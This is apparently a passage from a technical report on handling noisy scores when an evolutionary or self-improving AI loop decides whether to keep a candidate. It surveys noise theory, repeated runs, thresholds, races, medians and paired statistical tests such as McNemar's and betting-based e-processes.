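In evolutionary search, a version's fitness is its score. A mutation is a random change that turns a parent into an offspring. The population is the set of versions the search keeps at one time. If the search keeps only one version, the parent is the incumbent and the offspring is the candidate. The (1+1) evolutionary algorithm keeps one incumbent and tries one candidate per round.

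With posterior noise, the search tests the right solution, but the score includes a random error, as happens when an agent's score depends on the random seed. Prior noise changes the solution before the test, so the score is exact but belongs to a slightly different solution. *Analysis of the (1+1) EA for a Noisy OneMax* (Droste, 2004) suggests the prior noise model for cases where an error-prone process builds the tested object from its description. An example would be a set-up script that sometimes fails to install one of an agent's tools.

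Most proofs represent solutions as bit strings. One-bit noise flips one random bit with probability $p$ before scoring, while bit-wise noise flips each bit independently with a small probability.

### How the search loses good solutions

OneMax is the standard test problem. The score of a string of $L$ bits is the number of ones, so the best string is all ones. Droste's version of the (1+1) algorithm works as follows:

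1. Start with a random string.
2. Copy the incumbent and flip each bit of the copy with probability $1/L$, which changes one bit on average.
3. Score the copy, and score the incumbent again.
4. Keep the copy if its score is at least as high as the incumbent's, then return to step 2.

Suppose the string has 1,000 bits and 10 are still wrong. The next candidate has about a 0.4% chance of being one bit better and about a 36% chance of being one bit worse. Without noise, this imbalance does no harm because the gate rejects every worse candidate. With one-bit noise at $p$ = 1%, almost any flip lowers the incumbent's score, and a candidate that is one bit worse then ties with it and passes. About 1% of the worse candidates get through, which happens in about 0.36% of all rounds, so the search loses bits about as fast as it gains them.

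With $L$ bits and noise level $p$, gains and losses balance at about $pL$ wrong bits. The number of wrong bits fluctuates around that level roughly like a Poisson variable, so it is zero with probability about $e^{-pL}$. The time to reach the optimum therefore grows roughly like $e^{pL}$. For 1,000 bits, the search takes under 20,000 rounds without noise, several million with 1% noise, and tens of billions with 2%.

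This explains the threshold that Droste proved. The running time is polynomial in $L$ if $p$ grows no faster than $\log(L)/L$. If $p$ grows faster than that, the search almost never finishes in polynomial time.

The threshold varies with the problem and the noise model. LeadingOnes counts the ones before the first zero, so a single wrong bit near the start destroys most of the score. Antipov and Doerr cite a 2021 analysis by Sudholt that puts its threshold on the order of $\log(L)/L^2$. For 512 bits, ignoring constants, that is one disturbed scoring in about 40,000. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (Antipov, Doerr and Ivanova, 2024) cites proofs that for OneMax with normally distributed posterior noise, a variance of $1/(4 \log L)$ does no harm but a variance of 1 makes the running time exponential.

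A mature agent is in a similar position to a nearly perfect string, since most changes make it worse.

### Larger populations

Gießen and Kötzing showed that populations help a search withstand noise. According to Antipov and colleagues, they proved that a search on OneMax still takes polynomial time under one-bit noise if it keeps on the order of $\log(L)/p$ versions and drops the lowest-scoring one each round. They also analyzed a search that keeps one incumbent, which needs at least $L\log(L)/p$ candidates per round. Both bounds require larger populations for weaker noise, which makes little sense, and Antipov and colleagues took this as a sign that the theory was incomplete. Antipov and colleagues proved that on the order of $\log L$ candidates per round are enough to withstand bit-wise noise that disturbs a constant fraction of scorings, with a total of order $L \log L$ evaluations,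 the same as without noise.

So few candidates can be enough because the highest score in a round is usually accurate. Mutation leaves a string unchanged about 37% of the time, so 20 candidates include about seven copies of the incumbent. If noise disturbs each score 10% of the time, it disturbs all seven only once in ten million rounds. Near the optimum, prior noise also rarely raises a score, because few wrong bits remain for it to correct.

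Benchmark scores lack this protection because errors raise them as often as they lower them. The winner's curse then applies, so the proof does not justify simply writing more candidates per round.

### Implicit averaging against repeated scoring

A search can reduce noise by running each version several times and averaging the scores. *Evolutionary Optimization in Uncertain Environments* (Jin and Branke, 2005) calls this explicit averaging. Implicit averaging relies on a large population. A search that has found a promising region keeps many similar versions there, so a score that is too low for one version is likely to be offset by a score that is too high for another. If the population were infinite and each version had offspring in proportion to its score, noise would have no effect on selection.

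Researchers disagree about whether a fixed number of evaluations is better used to score more solutions or to score each solution more times. Fitzpatrick and Grefenstette (1988), in *Genetic Algorithms in Noisy Environments*, found that scoring more solutions less accurately sometimes makes the search more efficient, and supported this with a case study on aligning digital images. Jin and Branke report that, for an evolution strategy (a method for numerical problems) on a simple smooth function, Beyer found that repeated scoring worked better than producing more offspring. Later work by Arnold and Beyer favoured larger populations, provided that the algorithm averages several parents to produce each offspring and has a suitable ratio of parents to offspring.

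The last condition probably explains much of the disagreement. Averaging several selected solutions cancels part of their separate errors, whereas picking one winner keeps all of that winner's error. An algorithm can average two learning rates but not two sets of instructions, so a loop that rewrites text and keeps a single winner gets little implicit averaging.

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Depth over Fidelity in Fixed-Budget Noisy Evolution Strategies*, add that scoring every candidate $k$ times leaves only $1/k$ as many rounds for the same budget, and that much of the effort goes into separating candidates that are almost equal. Their method scores most candidates once and weights each by how likely it is to be among the best. This worked better than standard methods when noise often scrambled the ranking and the budget was tight. When the ranking was reliable, the softer weights weakened selection,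 so the method switches back to ordinary ranking. Their algorithm also learns from a weighted average of many candidates, which isn't possible for a gate that must accept or reject a single change.

More repetition is not always better. In *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails*, Qian and colleagues (2018) proved that on LeadingOnes, increasing the number of runs per version can cut the running time from exponential to polynomial, but a further increase can make the running time exponential again.

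*Runtime Analysis of the (μ+1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026) analyzes a model closer to self-improvement. The true effect of each change is drawn from the same normal distribution, with a negative average, however good the system already is. Each version gets one noisy score and keeps it. At each step, the search adds a changed copy of a random version to its population, then drops the version with the lowest score.

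Without noise, a single incumbent is best. A population of ten progresses at about 29% of the speed because most rounds modify inferior versions. With noise, a population of more than one did best in the simulations, and the best size grew with the noise. A likely reason is that a new version has to beat only the lowest score in the population, so a lucky high score does not block it.

The proofs cover only the noise-free case, and Lengler and Ravi do not settle whether the best population size in the simulations holds in the long run. The noisy simulations also assumed that the average change lowers the true score by five standard deviations of the true effects. In the two settings described earlier from Hu and Tang's experiments, the average harm was only about one standard deviation.

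### Whether to score the incumbent again

Most theoretical work re-scores the incumbent in every round, usually to prevent a lucky stored score from blocking later candidates (the lock-in described earlier). Prestwich, Tarim and colleagues similarly warn that repeated scoring may overvalue solutions when the search always keeps its best ones. Antipov and colleagues cite two analyses of an ant-colony algorithm, which finds short paths by reinforcing good routes. The algorithm handled random path lengths well with re-scoring but essentially failed without it.

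Lucky scores also affect searches that use language models. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) describes an evolutionary search over pipelines of small language models that write code. Each pipeline was scored on a single run of 25 problems, so one lucky answer added 4 points. Average scores over five runs were 5–7% lower than the single-run scores. The pipeline that did best on repeated runs did not come from the search with the highest recorded score.

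Antipov and Doerr's case for keeping the old score rests on a proof for the (1+1) algorithm on LeadingOnes. With one-bit noise of probability $q$ and a mutation that flips one bit, the expected number of rounds is at most about

$$\frac{(1+q)}{(1-q)^2}\,L^2.$$

Even if noise disturbs half of all scorings, this bound is only six times the noise-free one. The proof tracks whether the stored score is correct, too low or too high:

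1. From a correct score, the search moves to a score that is too high with probability at most $q/L$ per round, and to one that is too low with at most the same probability.
2. From either wrong state, it returns to a correct score with probability at least $(1-q)/L$, by producing a suitable new string and scoring it without noise.
3. Errors therefore arise about as rarely as the search repairs them, and they slow it down only by a constant factor.

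In experiments with 512 bits and noise that flipped one bit per scoring on average, the version with stored scores found the optimum in every run, while the version that re-scored the incumbent got less than a tenth of the way on average. An inflated stored score did hold up the search in one run with 256 bits, as is usually feared. Noise had hidden three wrong bits when the incumbent was scored, and the search needed more than nine million rounds to finish.

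This evidence applies only partly to benchmark scores, because lucky scores are rare on LeadingOnes with prior noise. Noise raises a score only if it corrects particular bits, whereas near the optimum almost any flip lowers it. Re-scoring a good incumbent is therefore more likely to give it an unfairly low score than to correct one that was too high. For bit-wise noise, the proof also requires mutation to change the solution more than the noise does.

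Lengler and Ravi's model allows a comparison under normally distributed errors, which are too high as often as too low. Suppose that changes lower the true score by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that each score has an independent error with standard deviation $s$. If the gate scores both versions once per round, the average change in the true score per round is

$$\frac{\varphi(1/\sqrt{v})}{\sqrt{v}} - \Phi(-1/\sqrt{v}), \qquad v = 1 + 2s^2,$$

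where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative probability.

| Error in one score, $s$ | Average change in true score over 100 rounds, with the incumbent re-scored |
|---|---|
| 0 points | +8.3 points |
| 0.5 points | +2.6 points |
| 1 point | −8.7 points |
| 2 points | −24 points |

With a stored score, the same system cannot keep getting worse. The stored score never falls, and each accepted candidate's error replaces the previous one instead of adding to it, so in the long run the true score rises as fast as the stored score. But progress may be extremely slow. In Lengler and Ravi's simulations, an error of twice the spread of true effects slowed a search with a single incumbent by several orders of magnitude.

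Re-scoring once per round is therefore riskier when execution noise is large compared with the real differences between versions. In this example, re-scoring becomes safe once $s$ is below about 0.6 points, which requires 11 runs of each version per round if a single run has an error of 2 points. Keeping the old score suits a system that still finds improvements large enough to beat a record score inflated by luck, but it can permanently stop a system near its ceiling from improving.

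Jin and Branke also describe a gate that accepts a candidate only if it beats the incumbent by a fixed margin. The margin reduces the harm from re-scoring without requiring as many runs, though it rejects small real improvements.

### Fixed test items

The theoretical results differ in their problems and noise models, but all of them assume that each scoring draws a new error.

| Result | Versions kept and tried | Problem and noise | Incumbent's score | Noise tolerated |
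|---|---|---|---|---|
| Droste | One kept, one tried | OneMax, one-bit prior | Re-scored | Up to the order of $\log(L)/L$ |
| Gießen and Kötzing | About $\log(L)/p$ kept, one tried | OneMax, one-bit prior | Re-scored | Any probability $p$ |
| Antipov and colleagues | One kept, about $\log L$ tried | OneMax, bit-wise prior | Re-scored | A constant rate |
| Sudholt | One kept, one tried | LeadingOnes, prior | Re-scored | Up to the order of $\log(L)/L^2$ |
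| Antipov and Doerr | One kept, one tried | LeadingOnes, prior | Stored | A constant rate |

A reused validation set breaks this assumption because its sampling error is the same in every evaluation. Implicit averaging therefore fails, as re-scoring does. The same chance selection of items helps or hurts similar versions, so a whole population of near-copies can score too high by the same amount.

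Jin and Branke's survey treats such errors separately from noise. When a true evaluation, such as an air-flow simulation, takes too much computation, engineers often replace it with an approximate model. The model's error is fixed and systematic, so repeated scoring cannot reduce it. The search therefore has to use the true evaluation from time to time. In a self-improvement loop, a confirmation set serves the same purpose.

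The noise model closest to a reused test set is frozen noise, which disturbs the scores once before the search begins and then leaves them fixed. Antipov and colleagues cite findings that the (1+1) algorithm is inefficient on the rugged landscapes this produces, where chance creates many false peaks. An algorithm that always replaces the current solution with the best new candidate, even a worse one, copes better because it can leave a false peak. But neighbouring solutions on a rugged landscape can have very different scoring errors, while an agent with one edited instruction inherits most of its predecessor's error.

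The proposer in these models is also simpler than a language model, because random mutation does not learn from earlier scores. *Closed-Loop Generative Selection* (2026) analyses searches that always keep their best solution and whose generator adapts as they run. It still models the error as random noise, with light or heavy tails. This analysis can show how unreliable scores affect a proposer that learns, but it does not cover a proposer that gradually learns which answers score well on a particular set of test items.

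## Repeating evaluations to reduce noise

A developer can reduce execution noise by running each version several times and averaging the scores. Each repetition takes as much compute as the first run, so the developer should measure the noise first.

### Measuring the noise

To measure execution noise, freeze the incumbent and run it $k$ times on the validation set, with a new random seed each time and everything else as it is in the loop. If the scores are $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and their average is $\bar{x}$, the noise in one score is

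$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x_i - \bar{x})^2}.$$

The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* reports on eight changes to the training of a small language model, each tested with one run. Six of them lowered the loss on test data, by 0.013 to 0.090. To see whether chance could explain this, the post also reports on retraining the unchanged model. Retraining with the original seed, on a different machine more than a month later, produced exactly the same weights, so repeating a run without changing the seed would not have revealed any noise. With two new seeds, the loss fell by 0.018 and 0.038, although the training was otherwise unchanged.

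The three losses have a standard deviation of 0.019. (The post gives 0.015 because it divides by $k$ instead of $k-1$.) The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.027. Three of the six gains were smaller than that, and two were less than twice as large. Only the gain of 0.090, from a learning-rate schedule, clearly stands out from the noise.

Three runs are too few to estimate the noise reliably. If the errors are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the true noise runs from half to six times the estimate. Ten runs narrow this to between 0.7 and 1.8 times, which is good enough for planning.

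### How many repetitions a comparison needs

Suppose that the gate runs both versions $m$ times and compares the averages. Execution noise then gives the difference a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/m}$. Two requirements determine $m$. An equally good candidate should pass only 5% of the time, which puts the threshold at 1.64 standard errors. The gate should also have 80% power, meaning that a candidate that is better by $d$ passes 80% of the time, so $d$ must lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Solving $d = 2.49\,s\sqrt{2/m}$ for $m$ gives

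$$m \approx 12.4\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2.$$

Detecting a gain as large as the noise in one score therefore takes 13 runs of each version, and detecting a gain half as large takes 50. If the incumbent already has so many runs that its average is nearly exact, the candidate needs only half of those 13 or 50 runs.

In *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) re-ran five configurations of Karpathy's *autoresearch* set-up with new seeds and found a standard deviation of about 0.0007 bits per byte. At that noise level, detecting a gain of 0.002 takes two runs of each version, or 20 minutes at five minutes a run. A gain of 0.001 takes seven runs each. A gain of 0.0005 takes 25 runs each, or more than four hours, in which the greedy loop would try about 50 edits.

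### What repetition cannot remove

When a test set consists of separate items, execution noise is only part of the error. Let $v_{\text{run}}$ be the variance per item that comes from randomness in the runs, and $v_{\text{item}}$ the variance between items in how much better the candidate does on average. The standard error of the measured difference, with $n$ items and $m$ runs, is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{v_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{v_{\text{run}}}{nm}}.$$

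Repetition divides the execution part of the standard error by $\sqrt{m}$ and leaves the sampling part as it was.

Suppose two versions are compared on 100 items, and their results differ on a fifth of the items in any single run. The total variance per item is then about 0.20, of which we assume 0.16 is execution noise and 0.04 is sampling noise. Suppose also that the candidate has the same true score as the incumbent but averages 4 points higher on these 100 items because they happen to suit it. The last column of the table shows how often the candidate passes a test that accounts only for execution noise and is meant to accept only 5% of worthless changes.

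| Runs of each version | Standard error from execution noise | Total standard error | Lucky candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | 4.5 points | 26% |
| 4 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 64% |
| 16 | 1.0 point | 2.2 points | 99% |

Repeating an evaluation on the same 100 items brings the average closer to the candidate's expected score on those items. If the candidate is overfitted to them, more repetition reduces the uncertainty around an inflated score without correcting it. Overfitted candidates become common in a loop that reuses its items for many rounds.

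Calibrating by re-running one version also measures only execution noise, so it misses the error that comes from using a limited set of test examples. This error matters a great deal for an agent that the developer tests on a few dozen tasks, but little for *autoresearch*, whose validation text is very long.

### Deciding where to spend the runs

The simplest plan gives every version the same number of runs, but this wastes runs on obviously bad candidates, and researchers have proposed many alternatives. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) describes several simple rules. Time-based re-sampling uses more runs late in the search, when the remaining differences are small. Rank-based re-sampling gives more runs to the leading candidates. A third rule re-runs each version until the standard error of its average falls below a set limit. For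 a self-improvement loop, the time-based rule follows from the formula for $m$, because each comparison needs four times as many runs when typical gains have halved.

**Thresholds.** A gate can also require a larger gain instead of a more precise score. In *Thresholding*, Markon, Arnold and colleagues (2001) proposed accepting a new version only if it beats the old one by at least a margin $\tau$. They noted that a search with stored scores already has such a barrier, because an incumbent with a lucky score is hard to beat. An explicit threshold lets the developer choose the barrier's size.

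Beielstein, Ewald and Markon, in *Optimal Elevator Group Control by Evolution Strategies*, turned this into a recipe for minimising a noisy score:

1. Choose the acceptable rate of false acceptances for round $t$ of $t_{\max}$, for example $\alpha(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{1 - t/t_{\max}}$.
2. Run the incumbent and the candidate $m$ times each.
3. Calculate the standard deviation $s$ of the scores.
4. Set $\tau = t_{2m-2,\,1-\alpha}\; s\sqrt{2/m}$, where the first factor comes from the $t$ distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in $s$.
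5. Accept the candidate if its average plus $\tau$ is still below the incumbent's.

At the start $\alpha$ is 50%, which makes $\tau$ zero and the gate greedy. $\alpha$ then falls slowly, to 35% halfway through the run and to the conventional 5% only after 99% of the rounds. A developer worried about false acceptances would want to lower $\alpha$ much sooner.

The method still worked well on its test problem, a neural network that assigns elevators to passengers, scored in a simulator with random arrivals. Across 80 optimization runs, controllers found with a threshold could handle about 2,070 passengers an hour, compared with 1,925 for controllers found by a search that kept its old versions and used no threshold.

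**Races.** If a round produces several candidates, a race stops testing each one as soon as its fate is clear. Heidrich-Meisner and Igel (2009), in *Hoeffding and Bernstein Races for Selecting Policies in Evolutionary Direct Policy Search*, used races to pick the best $\mu$ of $\lambda$ candidates:

1. Run every candidate once and mark it undecided.
2. Run each undecided candidate again and compute a confidence interval for its average.
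3. Select a candidate if its lower bound is above the upper bounds of at least $\lambda - \mu$ others. Discard it if its upper bound is below the lower bounds of at least $\mu$ others.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\mu$ candidates have been selected or the race reaches its limit on runs. At the limit, fill the remaining places by average score.
5. Raise the limit by half for the next race if this one ended undecided. Otherwise lower it by the same factor.

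The Hoeffding version takes its intervals from the inequality used earlier for test sets. After $t$ runs, the half-width is

$$R\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2b/\delta)}{2t}},$$

where $R$ is the range of possible scores, $b$ the number of intervals computed during the race and $\delta$ the allowed probability of error. The Bernstein version also uses the measured variance, which gives narrower intervals when the scores vary little compared with their range and there are enough runs.

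Heidrich-Meisner and Igel added the races to CMA-ES and tested them on simulated control tasks. CMA-ES is a search method for numerical problems that draws candidates from a normal distribution and learns the distribution's shape. On the simplest task, driving an underpowered car out of a valley, both races succeeded in more than 80% of trials under all nine settings, while plain CMA-ES with a fixed number of runs did so under 18 of 32 settings. On the hardest task, a swimmer with four segments, neither race reliably succeeded, probably because the limit on runs was too high and each round took too long.

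These guarantees are too weak to separate similar agents. With five candidates, a limit of 50 runs and $\delta$ = 5%, the Hoeffding half-width after all 50 runs is still 30 points on a scale of 100. A race over test items is more practical, because it treats each item as one run. On a set of 500 items in random order, the race would need about 150 items to eliminate a broken candidate that solves 20% of them when another solves 60%. Two candidates 5 points apart would both stay in the race for all 500 items.

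**Optimal computing budget allocation.** Chun-Hung Chen and colleagues developed this method for simulation studies in which the aim is to find the best of several designs. If design $i$ has noise $s_i$ and trails the leader by $d_i$, its number of runs should be proportional to $(s_i/d_i)^2$. The leader, $b$, gets

$$N_b = s_b\,\sqrt{\sum_{i \ne b} \frac{N_i^2}{s_i^2}}.$$

For example, suppose four designs have equally noisy scores, three of them trail the leader by 1, 2 and 4 points, and the budget is 150 runs. The method gives those three 64, 16 and 4 runs and the leader 66. Nobody knows the gaps beforehand, so the method starts with a few runs of each design, estimates the gaps, and assigns the remaining runs in batches, updating the estimates after each one. Its weakness in a self-improvement loop is that it concentrates runs on near-ties, where a wrong choice does the least harm.

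**Rank changes.** UH-CMA-ES, a version of CMA-ES that Hansen and colleagues published in 2009, measures directly whether noise is disturbing the selection:

1. Score all candidates in the round, then score a few of them again.
2. See how far the second scores move them in the ranking.
3. Compare the moves with those that a random ordering would produce.
4. If the moves are too large, use more runs per candidate in the next round. If they are small, use fewer.
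5. If the number of runs has reached its limit and the ranking is still unstable, make larger changes to the candidates.

Heidrich-Meisner and Igel note that this method sets one number of runs for the whole round, whereas a race sets it for each candidate. *Evolution strategies for robust optimization* (Kruisselbrink, 2012) compares the method in detail with two other promising schemes that also adjust the amount of averaging between rounds. Step 5 carries over well to language models because a proposer can be told to try larger edits when the gate can no longer distinguish between small ones.

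### When repetition helps in theory

Repetition can turn an exponential running time on OneMax with one-bit noise into a polynomial one, even if noise flips a bit in every scoring, according to *Running Time Analysis of the (1+1)-EA for OneMax and LeadingOnes* (2017). Qian and colleagues cite a proof that three runs per version are enough in that case, and another that a threshold of one point is enough without any repetition. They also cite a more general result by Akimoto and colleagues: if noise is added to the score and averages zero, a search with enough repetitions behaves as if there were no noise. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018) explains that the number of repetitions can be fixed in advance if the length of the search is known, and must otherwise adapt during the search.

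The failures occur when the noise does not average out, which is how Qian and colleagues explain why too many repetitions ruin the search on LeadingOnes. If noise always flips one bit, a perfect string of $L$ ones never gets a perfect score. A string with only its last bit wrong sometimes does, because the noise occasionally corrects that bit, and its average score is $1/L$ higher than the perfect string's. A moderate number of repetitions is too few to detect this difference, but a very large number does detect it, and the search then reliably selects the worse string. An overfitted test set has the same effect, because the wrong version again has the higher long-run average.

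In another example, each evaluation returns the true score half the time and otherwise returns that score reflected about a fixed value, so a good string appears as bad as it really is good. Every string then has the same average score, so repeating evaluations can't help, although keeping a modest population of solutions can.

They also construct a problem in which one stage of the search needs few repetitions and another needs many, so no fixed number of repetitions works. Adaptive sampling, which starts with a few runs and adds more until the difference between two versions is clear, solves the problem in polynomial time. The example is artificial, but it was the first theoretical support for a method that practitioners already used.

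### Medians and means

A few very inaccurate scores can distort a mean. Suppose an agent normally solves 60% of its tasks, but in 5% of runs the test machine fails and the score is zero. In a set of five runs, the chance of at least one failure is 23%, and a single failure lowers the mean by 12 points. The median stays at about 60% unless at least three of the five runs fail, which happens in about one in 860 sets of five runs.

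Doerr and Sutton (2019), in *When resampling to cope with noise, use median, not mean*, argue that the median is in many situations much more robust than the mean, and that rescaling the scores doesn't change which version has the better median. *On the Robustness of Median Sampling in Noisy Evolutionary Optimization* (2019) proves that, under one form of noise on OneMax, a search that uses means takes exponential time and one that uses medians takes polynomial time. The proof requires the median score to rise with the true score.

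The title of Doerr and Sutton's paper recommends the median over the mean, which is too strong as advice for self-improving systems. The true score is an average over all runs, including the bad ones, so if the candidate itself causes crashes, the median hides a real fault. *Robust Estimators for Stochastic Model-Based Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) likewise separates the quantities that the two methods estimate, and notes that the guarantees depend on the noise. Compromises include the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme scores at both ends, and the median of means, which averages the runs in groups and takes the median of the group averages. When errors are normally distributed, the median needs about 57% more runs than the mean for the same precision.

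A developer who uses medians should apply them to the scores of whole runs. The median result across runs on a single pass/fail item is a majority vote, so an agent that solves every item 60% of the time would appear to solve them all with enough runs.

### The two-seed rule in AutoScientists

Gao and colleagues built noise calibration into the gate itself. AutoScientists is a team of AI agents that share one incumbent and run experiments in parallel. A false acceptance misleads every later comparison by every agent, which the team calls "champion pollution". Let $\Delta$ be the candidate's measured gain and $\sigma$ the execution noise in one score. The gate works as follows:

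- If $\Delta > 2\sigma$, it accepts the candidate.
- If $0 < \Delta \le 2\sigma$, it runs the candidate again with a second seed and accepts it if both runs beat the incumbent.
- If $\Delta \le 0$, it rejects the candidate.

The system estimates $\sigma$ from evaluations it already runs, without separate calibration runs. Each time the middle case occurs, it gets two scores for the same code. Once it has three such pairs, it squares the difference within each pair, averages the squares, halves the result and takes the square root. It fixes the estimate after five pairs. The estimate is still imprecise at that point, since the 95% range for $\sigma$ is about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate.

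The rule still accepts many changes that have no effect on the true score. If the errors are normal, $\sigma$ is known exactly, and the incumbent's stored score equals its true score, such a change gains more than $2\sigma$ with probability 2.3%. It lands in the middle band with probability 47.7%, and half of those cases pass the second run. In total, the rule accepts 26% of these changes, compared with 50% under the greedy gate. Nearly all of them come through the second-seed branch, which requires the candidate to beat the incumbent twice but by any margin.

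The result depends heavily on the incumbent's own luck:

| Incumbent's stored score | Worthless change passes greedy gate | Worthless change passes two-seed rule | Real gain of $1\sigma$ passes two-seed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\sigma$ too low | 84% | 73% | 97% |
| Accurate | 50% | 26% | 73% |
| $1\sigma$ too high | 16% | 2.6% | 26% |
| $2\sigma$ too high | 2.3% | 0.05% | 2.6% |

If the stored score comes from one ordinary run, a worthless change passes 34% of the time on average. Later in a run, the stored score is probably too high, so the last two rows apply. If every candidate were evaluated twice and its average had to beat an accurate incumbent score by $1.16\sigma$, only 5% of worthless changes would pass. However, a real gain of $1\sigma$ would pass 41% of the time instead of 73%.

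In a test on the *autoresearch* task, AutoScientists started from an already improved script and accepted 7 of 93 experiments. If none of the 93 had had any effect and the stored score had been accurate, about 24 would have passed, so most proposals were probably harmful. One of the seven was a recalibration of the starting script's score rather than a new idea. The total gain was 0.0047 bits per byte, nearly seven times the noise in one score. Lucky random seeds could explain a gain of perhaps two or three times the noise, so most of the gain is probably real, at least on the validation text that the agents used throughout.

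### Repetitions, more items or more candidates

The runs that a gate uses to repeat evaluations could instead go to new test items or new candidates. The next table compares these options using the earlier example, with 100 items and variances of 0.16 and 0.04. It gives the average change in true score from 400 item evaluations of candidates and another 400 of the incumbent. It assumes the greedy gate, normally distributed effects and a fresh error in each comparison.

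| Use of the evaluations | Standard error of a difference | Average effect 0, spread 5 points | Average effect −5, spread 5 points | Average effect −1, spread 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One candidate, four runs on 100 items | 2.8 points | +1.7 | +0.23 | −0.24 |
| One candidate, one run on 400 items | 2.2 points | +1.8 | +0.30 | −0.19 |
| Four candidates in turn, one run each on 100 items | 4.5 points | +5.9 | −0.06 | −1.3 |

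In every column, adding new items reduces noise more than repeating runs does, because new items reduce both kinds of noise. One run on 400 items is as precise as 16 runs on 100 items. Repetition makes sense when no more items are available, or when setting up an item takes much longer than running it.

Trying more candidates is by far the best choice while proposals vary widely and are neutral on average, as they may be early in a search. Once the typical proposal is harmful, as in Hu and Tang's later rewrites, extra candidates mostly increase the chance that the gate accepts a harmful one.

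In the last column, every option makes the system worse because of the greedy gate. With 400 items, the threshold formula given earlier would require a measured gain of 5 points, and fewer than one proposal in 100 would pass.

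## Testing one candidate against the incumbent

More precise scores help little if the gate still accepts every candidate that scores higher than the incumbent. A statistical gate accepts a candidate only if one no better than the incumbent would be unlikely to score as well.

### Counting wins and losses

In a paired comparison, the gate runs both versions on the same $n$ items. An item is a win if only the candidate solves it, a loss if only the incumbent solves it, and a tie otherwise. With $w$ wins and $\ell$ losses, the measured gain is $(w-\ell)/n$. Ties are not evidence for either version, so the strength of the evidence depends on the $w+\ell$ items where the results differ.

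*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From* (2026) compares ways of choosing frames from a long video for a model that answers questions about it. Out of 200 questions, one method alone was right on 18 and the other alone on 17. With 35 disagreements, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is at least 8.3 points. Some other systems in the paper disagreed on 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions, so a 3.0-point gain between them was stronger evidence of a real improvement than a 3.5-point gain from choosing frames differently.

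Some versions are too close in performance for any realistic test set to separate. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), two language models differed on 241 items of Winogrande, a commonsense benchmark, and one led by a single item. Confirming a lead that small would take about 2.4 million items.

### The exact test for a fixed number of items

If two versions have the same true score, each differing item is as likely to be a win as a loss. The number of wins among $m = w + \ell$ differing items then behaves like the number of heads in $m$ tosses of a fair coin. The probability of at least $w$ wins is

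$$p = \frac{1}{2^m}\sum_{j=w}^{m}\binom{m}{j}.$$

The gate accepts the candidate if $p$ is at most a chosen level $\alpha$, usually 5%. This is the one-sided, exact form of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes 8 of 20 items, breaks 1 and ties on 11. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of at least 8 wins in 9 would be $10/512$, or 2%, so the new method passes. A candidate with 5 wins and 3 losses also raises the score, but a candidate only as good as the incumbent would do at least that well 36% of the time.

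Greedy gates accept changes on much weaker evidence. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* describes a greedy gate that accepted a change to a coding agent after 4 of 40 problems improved and 2 got worse, for which the exact test gives $p$ = 34%. The validation score rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, but the score on held-out problems fell. Nakajima's *Regimes* promoted five changes to an agent's instructions in one run, but only two would have passed at the 5% level, one with 9 wins and 2 losses and the other with 13 wins and 4 losses.

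Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, built the exact test into a gate for agents that edit their own written instructions. The gate can give each loss the weight of $a$ wins, because the harm of breaking a task the agent already solves may outweigh the benefit of solving a new one. The test then compares the share of wins with $a/(1+a)$ instead of one half. At the 5% level, a candidate with no losses needs five wins to pass if $a = 1$ and eight if $a = 2$. The gate also limits the share of previously solved items a change may break.

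Across five benchmarks and four language models, this gate raised the final score by an average of 8.7 points over the greedy gate. Without the significance test, the gain was 6.2 points, so the test added the other 2.5. The 6.2 points must come from the penalties for breaking solved items. Pairing alone can't explain them, because wins outnumber losses exactly when the measured score rises.

### Why repeated checks inflate errors

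The 5% error rate holds only if the developer fixes the number of items in advance and the gate tests once. Running an agent takes time, so it is tempting to test after every few items and stop when the result looks good. Each extra check is another opportunity for a lucky result. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the probability of at least one false positive when researchers repeat a two-sided 5% test on accumulating data from two equally good treatments:

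| Number of checks | Probability of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

With unlimited checks, a false positive is certain. Repeated checks also raise the exact test's false positive rate. A single check after 20 differing items requires at least 15 wins, which an equally good candidate gets 2.1% of the time. If the gate instead checks after every differing item up to the 20th, that candidate passes 9.9% of the time.

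*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) reports that in 1940 William Feller noticed this error in research on extra-sensory perception. It also quotes the lead author on a well-known study of "power posing", who later recalled running about 25 subjects, then 10, then 7, then 5, and checking the effect along the way.

### Testing by betting

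An e-process measures evidence as the wealth of an imaginary gambler who bets that the candidate is better. Shawn uses one in PACE, short for Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation. For each candidate, the gate works as follows:

1. Start with wealth $E = 1$.
2. Run both versions on the next item. After a tie, leave $E$ unchanged.
3. After a win, multiply $E$ by $1 + \lambda$. After a loss, multiply it by $1 - \lambda$. The bet $\lambda$ is the fraction of the wealth at stake.
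4. Accept the candidate as soon as $E \ge 1/\alpha$. If the items run out first, keep the incumbent.

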